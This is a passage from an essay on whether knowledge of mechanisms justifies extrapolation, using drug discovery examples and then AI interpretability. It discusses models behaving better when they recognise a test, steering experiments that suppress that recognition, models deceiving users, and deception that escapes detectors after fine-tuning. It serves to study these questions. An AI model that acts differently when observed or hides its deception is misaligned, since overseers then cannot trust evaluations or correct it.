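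Knowledge of a mechanism also comes from experiments, and those results have to hold outside the experiment too. In the laboratory, St John's wort increases the activity of liver enzymes that help break down many drugs and steroids. But a clinical study found that taking the herb did not lower levels of the steroid hormones it measured, presumably because the body compensated.

Khosrowi objects that the aflatoxin researchers wanted to know whether past exposure had caused existing cancers, whereas someone planning a new policy has to predict the effect of something the target population has never experienced. For example, free bed nets reduce malaria only if people hang them up, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Records from a region that has never had nets can't show how people there will use them.

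A new drug and an unreleased model are both in the same position as the nets. But Khosrowi allows that researchers can sometimes study part of the chain without trying the whole intervention, such as by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes. Drug companies routinely do this, as Vertex did with patients' cells and Roche with volunteers' blood.

### Easier to block an inference than to license one

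In *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) accept much of this criticism but separate two uses of mechanistic evidence. They doubt that it reliably supports extrapolating a result when the mechanisms match, but they consider it reliable evidence against extrapolating when the mechanisms differ.

Suppose that a mechanism has five stages and that each has a 90% chance, independently, of being the same in model and target. The chance that all five match is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If researchers check three stages and find that they match, the chance rises to 81%, which leaves a 19% chance that at least one of the unchecked stages differs. But if any of the three differs in a way that affects the outcome, researchers don't need to check the other stages to know that the model fails to match the target.

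Even five matches out of five wouldn't be conclusive, because the target may contain something else that cancels the effect. Pérez-González and Iranzo give the example of exercise, which reduces weight in soldiers on fixed rations. In people who choose their own meals, it also stimulates appetite, and they may eat enough to replace all the calories they burned.

Wilde and Parkkinen (2019), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, defend the positive use of mechanistic evidence with a case from the International Agency for Research on Cancer. The agency classifies benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke and coal tar, as carcinogenic to humans, although studies of people were inadequate to establish even a correlation. It relied on tumours in experimental animals, including mice, rabbits, monkeys, newts and ducks, and on consistent evidence about the mechanism, some of it from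 humans. Wilde and Parkkinen appeal to the robustness of this evidence. A result that appears in such different species is unlikely to depend on a quirk of any one of them.

However, the agency had to decide only whether the chemical can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Wilde and Parkkinen, following Steel, hold that a more precise claim needs a closer match between mechanisms. Deciding whether a chemical is a hazard is therefore easier than predicting how much a drug will help or how often a model will deceive its users.

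### Antibacterial drugs: the right target and the wrong test

Companies developing antibacterial drugs tested the value of mechanistic knowledge on a large scale. By the late 1990s, they could read a bacterium's genome, identify proteins it can't live without and screen compounds against each protein separately. GlaxoSmithKline's 67 screens of this kind, described earlier, yielded no broad-spectrum candidate fit for trials. In the 1930s, Gerhard Domagk had found a useful drug among a few hundred dyes without knowing what any of them acted on.

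Domagk tested the dyes on streptococci in culture and in infected mice. Scannell and colleagues recount that in 1932 he found one, KL-695, that protected the mice although it had no effect on bacteria in a dish. It worked in the mice because their bodies converted it into an active form. Further work on the dye led to Prontosil, the first of the sulfa drugs. Screens against a purified protein or live bacteria in a dish would have rejected KL-695 because they lacked this conversion step, which nobody had thought to include.

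The later screens left out different steps. A compound that blocks an isolated protein still has to reach that protein inside a living cell. Many dangerous bacteria, including *E. coli*, have two membranes. The outer one lets in mainly small, water-soluble molecules through narrow pores, but these molecules have difficulty crossing the inner one. Efflux pumps then expel many of the compounds that get in. If a compound's concentration inside the cell is only 1% of the concentration outside, it needs a hundred times the dose estimated from the isolated-protein test, which may poison the patient.

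The companies often had good evidence that their targets were essential, so the mechanism they relied on was correct, but it was incomplete because it began with the compound already inside the cell. A test on live bacteria covers both entry and action because the cell dies after both, which is the advantage Steel sees in comparing late stages.

Many researchers therefore went back to screening whole cells. One such screen, on a fast-growing relative of the tuberculosis bacterium, led to bedaquiline, which the FDA approved in 2012 for drug-resistant tuberculosis. Its developers later learned from resistant mutants that it blocks an enzyme the bacterium uses to produce energy.

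Whole-cell screens haven't solved the problem, though. Many compounds kill bacteria in a dish by damaging membranes, and would damage human cells in the same way. GlaxoSmithKline also ran a few whole-cell screens in those years, but they did not rescue the programme. Payne, Gwynn and colleagues, who reviewed the company's effort in *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007), put much of the blame on the compound library. An assay can only find a drug that is in the library, and chemists had built this one mostly for human targets. Molecules that suit human proteins tend to lack the properties that get a compound into bacteria.

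Other differences also favoured Domagk. He had no cheap, safe antibiotics to compete with, and he may have had easier discoveries left to make. When a drug acts on a single enzyme, bacteria can become resistant by changing that enzyme, so some targets were probably worse than they looked. Comparing the 1930s with the 1990s is therefore a poor way to judge the value of mechanistic knowledge. The comparison does show that detailed knowledge of one stage can make a company confident in a test that omits another.

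Doctors also don't need to know a drug's mechanism to use it. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) estimates that 7% of approved drugs have no known primary target and up to 18% lack a well-defined mechanism of action. Regulators could approve these drugs because trials had measured their effects on patients. Knowing the mechanism is most valuable when nobody can run such a trial, as is the case for rare and serious failures of AI models.

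### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

AI researchers have better access to their subject than biologists do. They can record every number a model computes, change some of them and run the model again. Anthropic used this access in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to investigate whether the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested (system card, September 2025).

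The method relies on representations, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. To look for a model's representation of being tested, researchers can record its activity on prompts that resemble tests and on prompts that resemble real use, then take the average difference between the two. They can then weaken the concept by subtracting this pattern while the model is running, a technique called steering, and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

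When Anthropic suppressed representations connected with being tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some scenarios. The company judged that recognising tests explained part but not all of the model's improvement over its predecessors. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation between good behaviour and remarks about tests.

A pattern in a model's activity that researchers label "this is a test" may partly represent "this looks fake" or "somebody is trying to trick me". Subtracting it could then make the model less wary of trickery. Such a model might well misbehave more, even in real use, and the result would look the same as if it had only stopped recognizing the test. Altering a model's activity can also make it behave erratically, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of subtracting random patterns of the same strength.

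Incomplete suppression is also a problem. In the earlier example, the developer measured a deception rate of 2% instead of the true 10% because her model recognised 80% of the scenarios as tests. If steering lowers that share to 40%, the measured rate rises to 0.6 × 10%, or 6%. She then knows that her first figure was too low, but she can't calculate the true rate unless she knows how much recognition remains.

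*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a useful positive control, a model trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) only when it thought it was being evaluated. Steering made the model write code as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained a cue that it was in a test. The technique can therefore reveal behaviour that depends on recognising a test. But the habit was harmless and deliberately trained, so the result may not hold for a model that learned in ordinary training to behave well when observed.

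Pérez-González and Iranzo's distinction fits this work well. If steering increases misbehaviour more than random patterns do, the developer has a good reason not to assume her test score will hold in real use. If misbehaviour doesn't rise, she has only a weak reason to assume the score will hold, because the model may be recognising the test in some other way, or the scenarios may differ from real use in ways unrelated to awareness.

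### How much understanding is enough?

Anthropic didn't need a full account of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 works to run this experiment. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether they should try to produce one.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent years on an ambitious approach to interpretability, trying to reverse-engineer a network into parts that people can understand. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why they changed course. Disappointed by the progress of that approach, they now start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable proxy task that stands in for it, and judge methods by how well they do on that task. They prefer to try simple methods before complicated ones, and they cite the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of work they want more of.

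The team's experience with sparse autoencoders had pushed it in this direction. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can label. Researchers had hoped that these features would be the natural units for understanding a model. When the DeepMind team used them to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data, a much simpler classifier trained on the same internal activity did better. The autoencoders would have seemed successful if the team had judged them only by how meaningful their features looked.

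Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the experiments on reward models described earlier, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that the field should still try to understand networks fully and is making measurable progress. In one line of work, he and his colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the connections are zero, then looked for the smallest set of parts that could do a simple task. For tasks such as choosing the right mark to close a quotation in computer code, they found sets small enough for a person to follow from beginning to end.

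One of these sets handled nested brackets. It judged nesting depth by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long stretch of text would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, which it did. Understanding the mechanism let them predict this failure before testing for it, which they could not have done from a list of correct answers. But the models were tiny by current standards and took a lot of compute to train for their ability, and counting brackets is a very different task from deceiving a customer.

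The two sides disagree partly about how much time there is. If very capable models arrive before anyone can fully explain even a modest one, the ambitious project will be too late to help, while the pragmatic one will at least have produced some working tools. They also disagree about what will happen when models change. A classifier that detects deception in today's models may fail on a later model that represents deception differently, and users who didn't know why it had worked would have little warning. A full explanation could provide that warning, but the antibacterial screens suggest that a partial one may not, and partial explanations are all anyone has for large models.

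Judging methods by results seems right insofar as an untested explanation may be wrong. But a proxy task is itself an assay. Detecting harmful requests in a prepared collection has a system, a readout and an unobserved endpoint, which is whether the classifier would catch the requests that do damage in use. Success on the task is informative only if methods that do better on it also tend to do better at the endpoint.

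Ambitious interpretability researchers also depend on proxies. They measure how few of a model's parts are enough to reproduce a behaviour, or how much worse the model performs without those parts. Neither measure directly shows that the explanation will hold on new inputs. The extrapolator's circle applies in both cases. To know that a proxy resembles the problem of detecting deception in a future model, researchers would need to know how that model will deceive, which is what the method is meant to find out.

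Training complicates this further, because an intervention can alter the causal structure it acts on. Steel also discusses this problem, and Trott retells his example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village. The water allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year, which at first made nearly everyone better off. But two crops required fast harvesting, so landowners hired machines in place of their poorer neighbours and stopped providing the feasts and bonuses that had kept those workers loyal. A correct account of the village economy before the project would have been a poor guide to how it worked afterwards.

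Fine-tuning can also make an explanation of a language model out of date. If a developer finds the pattern that accompanies deception and trains the model until that pattern no longer appears, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now deceive them through another pattern that her detector doesn't measure. She would have to look for the mechanism again in the new model, using a method that wasn't part of its training.
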